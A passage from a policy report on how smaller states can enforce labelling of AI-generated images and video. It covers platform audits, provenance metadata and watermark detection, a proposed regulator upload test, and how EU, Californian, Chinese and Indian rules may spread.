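*Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on the Canadian policy blog MediaPolicy.ca, stresses that Politico relied on an unnamed official. It objects that Meta would get news back without paying publishers under the law, while choosing which of them to pay for material used in its AI products. Google's agreement expires in 2029, when Google too could ask for easier terms.

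Earlier in November Meta's head of public policy in Canada, Rachel Curran, told Politico that trade talks would "very likely" settle the dispute. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, suspects that the remark was meant to put pressure on Canada, which had already dropped its digital services tax. Whether or not the deal happens, Meta has a reason to wait that the formula leaves out. If it had started paying in 2023, it would have had less to gain from a change in the law.

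An owner's convictions can lead a company to act against its financial interests. In August 2024 X could have named a legal representative in Brazil at little cost, but its owner, Elon Musk, was publicly fighting the judge over orders he regarded as censorship. X lost more than five weeks of business there, then paid its fines and met the court's demands. An owner with full control can make such a choice more easily than a manager who answers to other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, so its decisions partly depend on one person's views.

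X's experience also shows that a platform that ignores a rule may only postpone the cost of complying. The formula treats ignoring and complying as alternatives, but X paid for both. A block also costs a platform any users who leave for a rival and stay there. Both effects make ignoring a rule more expensive than the worked example suggests, especially for a platform with close competitors.

### AI features that platforms might withhold

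Companies have withheld AI features from particular markets over rules other than labelling. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' data or be fined 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Two weeks later Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil. The authority lifted its order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and let them object, and Meta launched its AI assistant there in October. Meta's response suggests that a company will switch off AI features even in a country with a huge number of users while it negotiates.

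A platform would be most likely to withhold a feature that earns little in the country, is easy to switch off there and is hard to label correctly. Four kinds of tool differ on these points.

| AI feature | Difficulty of labelling | Likely choice in a small market |
|---|---|---|
| Image and video generators built into the app | Low, because the platform knows which files it made | Label |
| Tools that make advertisements | Low, though a label may put customers off | Label, unless advertisers object strongly |
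| Dubbing a speaker into another language with a copy of their voice | Medium, because the law may not say whether a faithful translation counts as a deepfake | Withhold, if few people speak the language |
| Tools that put a real person's face or voice into a new scene | High, because a label does not settle consent or defamation | Withhold, or allow only with the person's consent |

These are guesses, but existing practice supports some of them. Meta's advertising tools and YouTube's generators already come with labels, so neither company would save much by withdrawing these tools from a country that required labels. Platforms are more likely to withdraw dubbing, because a small country with its own language may bring in too little revenue to justify even a modest legal risk. People there would then lose a useful service, and teachers and small businesses might press the government to relax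 the rule.

A platform can meet limits on what its chatbot says by making it decline certain questions in that country, so it would probably keep the chatbot available. Brazil's 2026 election rules, for example, forbid AI systems to rank or recommend candidates or to express a preference, according to Meta's guide for advertisers. The TSE (2026) also restricts the publication of new synthetic content that uses a candidate's image or voice, whether or not anyone pays to promote it. If other states adopt similar election rules, platforms may find it simpler to turn off voice and face cloning tools during campaigns than to check each clip.

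A platform that withheld its own AI generator from South Korea and Vietnam would avoid most of its labelling duties there, because the two countries' laws do not clearly cover what users upload. This would do little to stop deception, since a user could still make the finance minister clip with another company's tool and upload it, and the platform would have no clear duty to label it.

If a law did cover uploads, withdrawing would be harder. Refusing one type of advertisement is fairly simple, but a platform has no reliable way to recognise every AI-made video that people upload. With little effort, it could hide in that one country every video whose uploader had declared the use of AI. Uploaders who wanted an audience there would then have a good reason not to declare it, while scammers, who would not have declared it anyway, would be unaffected.

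## Why a labelling duty is harder to check than a removal order

Officials can check compliance with a removal order in a minute. The order names a post, and anyone in the country can open the link to see whether it is still there.

Unlike a removal order, a labelling duty doesn't list the posts it covers, and neither the state nor the platform could easily compile such a list. On a phone, a deepfake that the platform missed can look the same as a genuine recording, so the regulator has to show that AI made an unlabelled clip before it can accuse the platform of failing to label it.

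Platforms' own totals are not much help in measuring compliance. TikTok (2026) reported in March that its methods had helped to label more than 1.3 billion videos. To turn that into a compliance rate, a regulator would need to know how many AI-made videos TikTok carries, and nobody outside the company does. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, about 1.42 million of the 153 million entries on synthetic media record a label, but Sekwenz warns that this cannot establish how often platforms label such content. TikTok and YouTube do not seem to use the database's synthetic-media tag at all, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues.

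A state could avoid the problem by ordering labels one post at a time, as Singapore does with corrections, but the orders would cover only the posts its officials had found.

### How a platform decides what to label

A platform can learn that a video is AI-made from the uploader, the file's metadata, a hidden watermark or a classifier, which is software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it.

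Asking uploaders to declare AI content is the cheapest method, but scammers will not do it. Honest uploaders also have a reason not to, because some studies have found that posts with AI labels attract less engagement. Even so, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok.

Labelling from metadata doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty. Six of the ten AI tools in their tests write a signed record in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The platform can read the record on upload, check the signature and add a label. But the record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. Filming the finance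 minister clip off a laptop screen also creates a new file with no record of the AI tool.

Tools also write their records in different formats. Meta's image generator uses a field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In a March 2026 test, Instagram recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. A platform can also read a record without showing viewers anything. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator, a publication on online deception, that platforms sometimes use the data only internally.

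A hidden watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. OpenAI has added SynthID, Google's watermark, to its images since May 2026 and to supported audio since July, partly because it can survive a screenshot. But a platform needs the matching detector to find a watermark. TikTok began adding its own to some videos in 2026, and says it is one "that only we can read". If somebody reposts such a video on Facebook, the watermark may still be there, but Facebook cannot read it.

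Of these methods, only classifiers can catch an unmarked file from a dishonest uploader. YouTube began using one in May 2026 for videos whose creators had not said whether they used AI, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Creators who think the label is wrong can remove it, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file carries C2PA metadata showing that AI made all of it. A scammer could presumably remove a correct label in the same way.

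Suppose people upload a million videos to YouTube, of which 100,000 are AI-made, and a classifier catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It would label 80,000 AI videos correctly and 18,000 genuine videos wrongly, so nearly one label in five would be false. If a regulator pushes a platform to catch more deepfakes, the platform may therefore also label more real footage as AI-made.

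### What the test uploads showed

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers checked each file for signals, posted it on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from an empty account, and looked for a label after 24 hours. YouTube took only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 (61%).

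| Platform | Must uploaders declare AI content? | What the platform says it detects | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio only | Files from Meta's AI tools and industry-standard signals | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people | TikTok's AI effects and C2PA metadata | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% |
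| X | No | Not stated | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content | Files from YouTube's AI tools, C2PA metadata and its own classifier | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% |

The last column comes from ordinary posts that the team collected separately. Instagram did best on the uploads, but viewers have to tap to find many of its labels. A state that wants people to notice labels would have to count these hidden ones separately.

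The results depended heavily on which tool made the file. The platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini but only one of seven from Kling AI, a video and image generator. X labelled only files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. TikTok did not label either OpenAI file, although both carried the C2PA metadata that TikTok says it reads.

Two of the 17 files, both from a tool called Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. YouTube labelled the Luma video anyway, so its classifier probably detected it.

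These samples are small, particularly for comparing platforms. YouTube labelled five of eight uploads, so its true rate on files like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 86%.

Most of the original signals were missing when the team downloaded the posts again, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise files from their own companies, which suggests the watermarks survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, where another platform could read it.

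### Deepfakes that people actually see

Many real deepfakes reach a platform without the intact marking that a test upload carries. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts at the end of August 2026 to find out what viewers see. They searched the four platforms for 15 words linked to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five linked to AI. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and judged which were deepfakes under the European Commission's guidelines.

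The sample contained 75 deepfakes. Of these, 43 came from searches for risk-related words, and only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried an AI label from the platform's own system. Labelling rates on individual platforms ranged from 20% to 50%. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The figure, 14 out of 43, is an estimate from one small sample, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to just under a half. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts that the researchers had judged unclear or genuine.

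When two trained researchers judged whether the same post counted as a deepfake, they agreed 84% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. A regulator's inspectors would presumably disagree about as often, and a platform facing a fine would have good reason to contest the doubtful cases.

Much of the gap between 61% and 33% probably exists because many deepfakes reach platforms without a readable mark. If half of all deepfakes arrived with one, and a platform labelled 61% of those and none of the others, it would label about 30% of the total. The half is a made-up figure, but the example shows how a platform could get much better at reading marks and still leave most deepfakes unlabelled.

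### Earlier audits and how fast the results change

For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

Alexios Mantzarlis repeated the exercise for Indicator in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Results varied with the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload, so a regulator's tests from an office computer may not show how platforms label posts in a country where most people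 post from phones.

Six months later, Instagram labelled 82% of the uploads in the September audit. The two tests used different tools, so some of the rise may come from the mix of files, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. YouTube, by contrast, labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March but missed the only OpenAI video in the September test. Results can change this much in six months, so a regulator's evidence about a platform could be out of date before a case reached court.

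Studies of ordinary posts from 2025 found lower labelling rates than the 2026 audit did. In June 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, searched Instagram and TikTok for common hashtags. About a quarter of the top results contained AI-made content. About half of that content on TikTok carried a label, counting AI hashtags in the caption, and less than a quarter did on Instagram. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports that users often hid their disclosures in a long list of hashtags, and that Instagram's website showed no AI labels, which Instagram has since fixed.

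In August 2025 AI Forensics looked at TikTok accounts that post AI content automatically. Creators had labelled about 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, but TikTok itself had labelled only 1%. TikTok was then relying almost entirely on the people who run these accounts to be honest about using AI.

In October 2025, fact-checkers also sampled 500 posts for each of six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, according to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026). Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation carried a visible label, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. Of these studies, this one comes closest to what a national regulator would want to know, because the researchers sampled each country separately and gave widely viewed posts a better chance of selection.

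### Whether a small country gets the same labels

None of these audits compared a large market with a small one. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched only in English and did not test whether the uploader's country or language made a difference. A file's metadata is the same in every country, so a platform could easily read it in all of them. But the platform decides separately whether to display the label in each country, in a language people there can read.

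A platform can show a label only to viewers in certain places. During Poland's 2025 presidential election, TikTok put links to official information on some political videos, and only people physically in Poland could see them, according to AI Forensics' *Tiktok's Polish Elections Labels* (2025). These were not AI labels, but a platform could limit AI labels in the same way, and officials testing from outside the country would then miss labels that users inside it see.

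Labels may also be unavailable in the local language, as in a case from Iraqi Kurdistan. Less than two weeks before the region's elections in October 2024, a media outlet linked to one of the main parties posted a recording in which two leaders of the rival party appeared to plan to rig the vote. Two users reported it to Facebook, and Meta closed both reports without review. Meta labelled some other posts containing the same audio but not this one, which had about 200,000 views. Its labels for manipulated media were not available in Sorani Kurdish, although Facebook itself was. In *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale* (June 2025), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, overturned Meta's choice and required a label.

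Meta said it had labelled only some copies to avoid false positives. In Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), the company added that it now also labels identical copies it identifies, and that these labels are available in more than 70 languages but not in every language its apps support. A labelling law could explicitly require labels in the national language, and officials could check this with one phone.

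At the time of the Kurdish case, Meta could automatically label only still images. As late as March 2026, labels on videos on Meta's platforms depended on the uploader's declaration or on a rare referral to Meta's policy staff, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. The board was ruling on a fake video of destroyed buildings in Haifa, which a user in the Philippines had posted during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Six people reported the video, but Meta reviewed none of the reports. By September 2026 Instagram was labelling videos from six of the eight tools in the upload test, so video labelling, at least, has improved.

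### A test that a small regulator could run

A regulator does not need a platform's permission to repeat the upload test, and it can do so cheaply with a few phones and subscriptions to AI tools. It could proceed as follows:

1. Make 100 images and videos with the AI tools that people in the country use most, showing harmless scenes with no real person in them.
2. Check that each file carries a machine-readable marking, and keep a copy.
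3. Upload the files from inside the country, on ordinary phones and from several accounts, without declaring that they are AI-made.
4. After 24 hours, look at each post on another phone set to the national language, and record whether a label appears and where.
5. Download the posts, check whether the marking is still there, and delete them.

If the platform labels 61 of the 100 marked files, the margin of error is just under 10 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 100)), so the 95% interval runs from roughly 51% to 71%. If the law required platforms to label at least 90% of marked files, this platform would clearly have failed. A result of 85 would be less conclusive, because the interval would run from about 78% to 92% and the platform could say that it met the standard. Testing 400 files would halve the margin.

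The interval assumes that the 100 files are a random draw from the marked files people upload. This is not quite true, because the regulator chose the tools. More Gemini files would probably raise the result, and more Kling files would lower it. The regulator should therefore publish the mix in advance or base it on a survey of which tools people use.

The 39 unlabelled files are stronger evidence than the percentage. The regulator made them all, so the platform cannot argue that any of them might be genuine, and the copies show that the files were marked before upload. The test in effect provides the list of items that a labelling duty lacks. However, it proves a breach only if the law requires platforms to read markings and show labels, which the South Korean and Vietnamese laws do not clearly do. It would be much better suited to Taiwan's plan for platforms to scan files for hidden markings.

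A regulator should also upload 100 genuine videos, because a platform that labelled everything would otherwise pass the test. If the platform labels none of the genuine videos, its rate of false labels is probably below 3%. On a platform that receives a million genuine videos a month, that could still mean up to 30,000 wrong labels.

The same method could show whether a platform treats a small country worse than a large one. Regulators in two countries could upload the same 100 files on the same day. If 61 got labels in one country, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference only if about 74 or more got them in the other. EU regulators would be good partners because they have their own reasons to run the test.

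The test misses everything that arrives without a marking, including files from open-weight models, clips filmed off a screen and files whose metadata a chat app removed. A regulator can add a batch of each to measure how well the platform's classifier works, but it could hardly fine a platform for missing them unless the law requires a classifier. The test also doesn't measure how many of the deepfakes people see are labelled. A platform could score 100 and still show the finance minister clip to a million people without a label, if its maker used a tool that leaves no mark.

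A platform might also recognise the regulator's accounts and treat them better than others. The regulator could make that harder by varying the accounts and dates, or by asking journalists or universities to run the same test.

### Why outsiders often cannot read a watermark

Anyone can inspect C2PA metadata with free software, but checking for a hidden watermark usually requires a detector controlled by the watermark's maker. The watermarking tool uses a secret key to choose which tiny changes to make, and the detector needs the same key to find them. Companies keep the detector private partly because someone who can query it freely can keep editing a fake until the detector no longer finds the mark. Someone who learns how the mark works might also add it to genuine footage, so that a real recording of a minister taking a bribe would test as AI-made.

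*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) concludes that letting the public detect text watermarks carries a real but limited risk. It proposes splitting the watermark across several independent keys and publishing only one, so that the company can use the others to detect attacks on the public part. Nobody seems to have shown that this works for video.

Public detectors exist, but they are patchy. Anyone signed in to Gemini can check a file for Google's watermark, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Google's more complete detection portal is open to active journalists and verification professionals with a corporate email address, and the *SynthID Detector onboarding form* does not mention regulators. OpenAI's tool, which developers can also build into their own software, covers only OpenAI's content. If it finds no mark, the result is inconclusive,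 because somebody may have removed one. Meta and TikTok introduced detectors during 2026, according to the association of European public broadcasters (EBU, 2026).

Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS looked at 13 AI companies in August 2026, after laws in California and the EU began to require detection tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the available detectors recognised every image made with its own company's tool. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a suspicious clip is genuine, even when the regulator knows which company's detector to try.

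The voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act should improve this. It asks providers to offer users and authorities a detection tool, as a public specification, software or an online service, according to *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. The tool must normally be free, and market surveillance authorities get free access with no limit on volume, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Denmark's authorities would presumably get this access, while Taiwan's or Vietnam's would have to rely on whatever providers offer the general public.

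Access to a detector also doesn't show how reliable it is. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot check what companies promise about the text watermarks they have deployed. It calls for detectors that report a confidence score rather than a yes or no, audits by accredited bodies, and detection that works across companies. A score would help a regulator with images and video too, because a borderline result and a near-certain one justify different action.

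### The data a regulator would have to ask for

Uploads can show how a platform handles files the regulator made. To learn what the platform does with everyone else's, the regulator needs information that only the platform has:

- the number of posts labelled in the country each month, split by declaration, metadata, watermark and classifier, and how many labels creators later removed;
- a random sample of the posts that people in the country saw, weighted by views, with a field that shows whether each had a label;
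- for any post the regulator asks about, a record of which signals arrived with the file and why the platform did or did not add a label.

Official access for researchers does not currently provide the data needed to check labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to scrape public pages because the platforms' official research tools leave out AI labels. Science Feedback and its partners requested data under EU law in January 2026 and had received no reply when they published their results. Smaller states can expect even less access unless their own laws require platforms to respond.

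A duty to hand over data is also easier to enforce than a duty to label, because officials can see whether the data has arrived. When Australia fined X for not answering a regulator's questions, the regulator did not have to prove anything about individual posts, although the appeals were still slow.

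## Relying on the rules of larger markets

A smaller state would have less to enforce if companies already followed a larger market's labelling rules everywhere. Vietnam has little power over a foreign company that makes a video generator, but the EU has much more. If the company marks its files to satisfy the EU, clips watched in Hanoi may carry the same marks. Whether this happens depends on what the larger markets require and how easily a company can follow a rule in one place and ignore it elsewhere.

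### What four large markets require

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older systems | 2 August 2026, with platform duties from 1 January 2027 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Must AI tools mark their files? | Yes | Yes, if they have more than 1 million monthly users | Yes | Yes |
| Must platforms label what users post? | Not directly | They must show provenance data that they find | Yes | Yes, if they have at least 5 million users in India |
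| Must platforms keep the marking? | No, the EU only encourages it | They must not knowingly strip it | Yes | Services must not let users remove it |

The EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. All the audits of AI labels described so far took place before that date, so none of them measured labelling with the marking duty fully in force.

The voluntary code has gained signatories since the summer, reaching 266 by 18 November (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that had signed both. Signatories can rely on the code in every member state. The Commission warns that a company using another method has to show that it is adequate, and that different national authorities will assess this separately.

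Article 50 also covers providers outside the EU if people use their output in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Three percent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $6 billion.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, sets out its terms. Providers must offer a free tool that detects their own output and put a hidden record in every image, video and audio file, giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. Users can choose whether to add a visible label. If a licensee changes the system so that it no longer adds the record, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation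 that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million.

From 1 January 2027, California's law will also apply to platforms with more than 2 million monthly users. They must check files for provenance data in widely used formats and tell users when it shows that AI made the content. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. South Korea and Vietnam left this duty out of their laws.

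China makes platforms do more than the EU or California does. Its measures require them to verify, disclose and preserve labels, according to the English summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. App stores have duties too, as OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes. A platform must tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). A post is confirmed if the file contains a marking, possible if the uploader declares it as AI content, and suspected if the platform finds other traces. A platform can therefore show when it is unsure, which makes a wrong label on a genuine video less damaging.

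The Chinese rules are also fairly cheap to follow. Platforms can use metadata instead of complex watermarks and don't have to run AI detectors, according to an official at the internet regulator quoted in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that Douyin, Xiaohongshu and other Chinese services had added watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools when enforcement began. In June 2026 the regulator's reporting centre opened a channel for the public to report poorly labelled deepfakes, according to Simmons & Simmons.

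India's rules cover synthetic images, audio and video that look or sound real. AI tools must label this content and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata in it. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic posts. The government dropped an earlier proposal that the label cover at least a tenth of the picture.

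### When one market's rule spreads

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known account of how one market's rules spread, in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Bradford argues that companies will apply a rule worldwide, without any treaty, when five conditions hold:

- the market is too valuable for companies to leave;
- its authorities are able to enforce the rule;
- the rule is stricter than those of other countries, so obeying it satisfies them too;
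- companies cannot escape the rule by moving, usually because it protects consumers who stay where they are;
- it is costly or impractical to make one version of the product for that market and another for the rest.

Two EU rules on the iPhone had different effects elsewhere because Apple could easily limit only one of the changes to the EU. Apple switched to USB-C charging ports worldwide in 2023, as an EU deadline approached, because making two sets of phones would have been expensive. In 2024 another EU law forced Apple to accept rival app stores. Apple allowed them only in the EU, since software can check where a phone is. Japan got them nearly two years later, after passing its own law.

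The table applies the conditions to the EU's rules on AI content.

| Condition | Marking by an AI tool | Visible label on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable market | Yes | Yes |
| Able to enforce | Probably, though the duty is new | Yes, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover |
| Strict rule | Yes, for nearly all synthetic images, audio and video | Weak, because a label is one of several ways to reduce risk |
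| No escape by moving | Yes, the law covers output used in the EU | Yes, the law covers services offered to people in the EU |
| Hard to limit to one market | Yes, for a tool that sells the same product everywhere | No |

An AI toolmaker that had built a marking system for Europe would save very little money by switching it off for customers in Vietnam. It would also take a legal risk, because if a Vietnamese customer's clip spread to Germany, people would be using an unmarked output in the EU. The simplest policy is to mark everything. This would help with the finance minister clip even if the person who made it lived in a third country, provided they used a commercial tool and didn't remove the mark.

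Marking will not reach every tool, because a company that sells only in South-East Asia may ignore EU rules, and a large company can run separate products for separate markets.

Visible labels are easy to limit to one country, so the EU's rules need not change what Vietnamese viewers see. Platforms may still choose to show the same label everywhere because one design is easier to maintain. Websites did something similar with cookie pop-ups, although they could have limited them to Europeans. Michael Davis, a researcher in Sydney, told RMIT that it was "quite possible" Australia would benefit from the EU's labelling rules in the same way. But platforms may be less likely than websites to do this, because a platform like Instagram already knows roughly where its users are, while a website owner who buys a ready-made pop-up has little reason to find out.

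California's ban on stripping metadata should spread more easily than a label. A platform usually processes a video when somebody uploads it, before it knows who will watch, so it would be awkward to keep the metadata only in copies meant for Californians. If platforms change the process for every upload, a clip posted in Jakarta will keep its metadata too, although Indonesian law does not require it.

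### Marks and labels found abroad

The September 2026 upload test produced some direct evidence of spillover. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the metadata "AIGC - Label 1" in an image and a video from Kling AI, which belongs to the Chinese company Kuaishou, and in a video from another tool, HappyHorse. China's technical guide for images prescribes metadata named "AIGC" with a field called "Label", according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content*. The match suggests that both toolmakers applied China's marking rules to files they made for researchers in Europe.

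CapCut, a video editor from the Chinese company ByteDance, used the C2PA format instead. ByteDance has a separate editor, Jianying, for mainland China, so it can easily follow different rules at home and abroad. A marking duty in one market therefore may not spread to others when a company already runs two versions of its product.

A mark that travels with a file is useful only if the platform receiving the file can read it. In the upload results, the four platforms labelled 28 of 38 uploads that carried C2PA records (74%), but only 4 of 11 that carried the Chinese-style field (36%). Six of the seven unlabelled uploads with the Chinese-style field came from Kling, so the problem may lie with one tool, and YouTube may have caught some files with its own classifier. Still, these results give a smaller state some reason to prefer C2PA if it wants foreign platforms to recognise its marks.

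The EU's code has also attracted companies from outside the bloc. The European Commission lists McCann advertising agencies in Belgrade, Podgorica, Sarajevo, Skopje and Tirana as signatories to the section on visible labels. Their countries hope to join the EU, and McCann agencies in Ljubljana and Zagreb also signed, so shared clients or a group policy may explain the signatures. They are weaker evidence of the code's wider reach than signatures from agencies in Lagos or Hanoi would be. Signing also does not show that these agencies label advertisements that run only in their own countries.

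There is much less evidence on platforms' visible labels. Meta, TikTok and YouTube introduced AI labels before the EU's and India's labelling duties began, so a label shown to users in Hanoi would not prove that either law was the cause. Meta's lack of labels in Sorani Kurdish is evidence that a label available in one market can be missing in another.

China's strict rules for platforms are unlikely to spread, because China blocks Instagram, YouTube and X, and ByteDance runs Douyin there instead of TikTok. India's rules are more likely to spread because Indians use the same global apps as their neighbours. A regulator in Nepal could check cheaply whether labels shown in India also appear in Nepal by opening the same posts in Delhi and Kathmandu on the same day. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

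### What smaller EU members can do

Article 50 is part of smaller EU members' own law, but they have less freedom than Vietnam or Taiwan to add to it. Under the country-of-origin principle in the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, an online service mainly follows the law of the member state where it is based. Google, Meta and TikTok all have their EU bases in Ireland.

Austria passed a law in 2021 that required platforms to set up systems for reporting illegal content and publish regular reports, with fines of up to €10 million. The Irish companies of Google, Meta and TikTok challenged it. In November 2023 the EU's top court ruled in *Google Ireland* (case C-376/22) that a member state may not impose "general and abstract" duties on platforms based in another (Court of Justice of the EU, *Combating illegal content on the Internet*, press release, 2023). The court applied the same principle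 against Italy in May 2024, in a dispute over extra duties for online intermediaries and search engines (Agence Europe, *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms principle of free movement of services*). If Slovenia passed a law requiring every platform to label AI videos, Ireland-based platforms could very likely get it set aside in the same way.

A member state can still act against one service at a time. In June 2026 the court held that France could use individual decisions to impose age checks on pornographic sites run from the Czech Republic, if the sites actually harmed a recognised aim, such as public policy or public security, and the measures were proportionate. France first had to ask the Czech authorities to act, and then notify both them and the Commission (Court of Justice of the EU, *Information society services*, 2026). In an emergency a state can skip these steps. Sousa's *Grand Chamber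 clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability* (2026) adds that the country-of-origin principle also covers general criminal and traffic laws if they govern how an online service operates. Slovenia therefore could not avoid the principle by putting a platform labelling duty in its criminal code.

If a fake video of Slovenia's finance minister set off a run on the banks, Slovenia could probably order Instagram to label or hide that video at once and tell Ireland afterwards. It could not use the same power to make Instagram label AI videos in general.

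Another part of the June ruling could matter more for deepfakes. The court held that a service has control over users' posts if its algorithm determines how and in what order they are shown, and so cannot claim the legal protection given to neutral hosts. Instagram's and TikTok's feeds seem to fit that description. But the case concerned a driving app that showed users' reports of police checks, and courts have yet to settle how the ruling fits with the Digital Services Act. If the ruling extends to social media, platforms would have a new reason to look for fraudulent deepfakes, whether or not a labelling rule applies.

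The EU also splits enforcement among several offices. For a clip that people see in Slovenia, it would work roughly like this:

| Possible breach | Who can act |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT does not mark the file | The Commission's AI Office, because OpenAI makes both the tool and the model behind it |
| A small company's app, built on another firm's model, does not mark the file | A national market surveillance authority |
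| An advertising agency in Ljubljana publishes the clip without a label | Slovenia's market surveillance authority |
| Instagram fails to reduce the risk from deepfakes across its service | The Commission, under the Digital Services Act |
| A smaller platform based in Ireland ignores reports of illegal clips | Ireland's media regulator, under the same Act |

The European Commission calls the AI Office's role in enforcing Article 50 "limited", but that role covers most of the best-known generators and AI tools inside the largest platforms. That leaves Slovenia's own authority to oversee mainly domestic agencies and smaller AI toolmakers, much as Vietnam's labelling rules mostly affect Vietnamese businesses.

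Slovenia, with about 2 million people, benefits greatly from EU enforcement. On its own it could hardly threaten Meta with a fine of several billion dollars, but the European Commission can under EU law. The Commission can also act quickly when a member state has an urgent problem. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, 11 days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the country's presidential election.

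A state that relies on a larger market's rules mainly loses control over timing and priorities. The Commission took two years from opening its case against X to issuing its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million in December 2025, and that case did not concern AI labels. Slovenia can complain and supply evidence, but it cannot decide which case comes first. Poland, which has requested a €250 million fine on Meta, is in the same position. Taiwan's fines are far smaller, but its own ministry chose which advertisements to penalise and when.

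### Smaller states acting together

States outside the EU could combine their markets without giving up their own laws. South-East Asia looks like the best place to try this because it has 22.3% of TikTok's advertising audience. Its share of revenue is much smaller. If its six largest economies each had as much digital advertising as Indonesia, together they would have about 2.5% of the world total.

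Joint enforcement can still change a platform's choice. In the earlier made-up example, the platform ignored one country's rule because doing so cost $157,000, while offering the label in eleven countries cost $550,000. If all eleven countries enforced the rule with the same small fine and the same risk of a block, ignoring it would cost about $1.7 million. Complying would then be much cheaper, as long as the countries accepted the same label.

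ASEAN, the region's main intergovernmental body, is not well suited to imposing such a rule because it works by consensus and has no regulator. Its voluntary 2025 guide to generative AI recommends that companies make clear where AI content comes from. Members' laws also differ. Vietnam requires labels on misleading synthetic content, Singapore prefers orders about particular posts, and Malaysia licenses large platforms. Indonesia is preparing a presidential regulation that would require labels on output from high-risk AI, so it may not cover ordinary video generators. The president had not signed it by August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons.

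A joint office for platform orders would also be politically difficult. Vietnam uses its influence over platforms to hide activists' pages, and the office would give it another way to press for that. Democracies in the region would have good reason to stay out, and platforms to resist. Agreeing on one label and one testing method would carry less risk, because no state would have to support another's removal orders.

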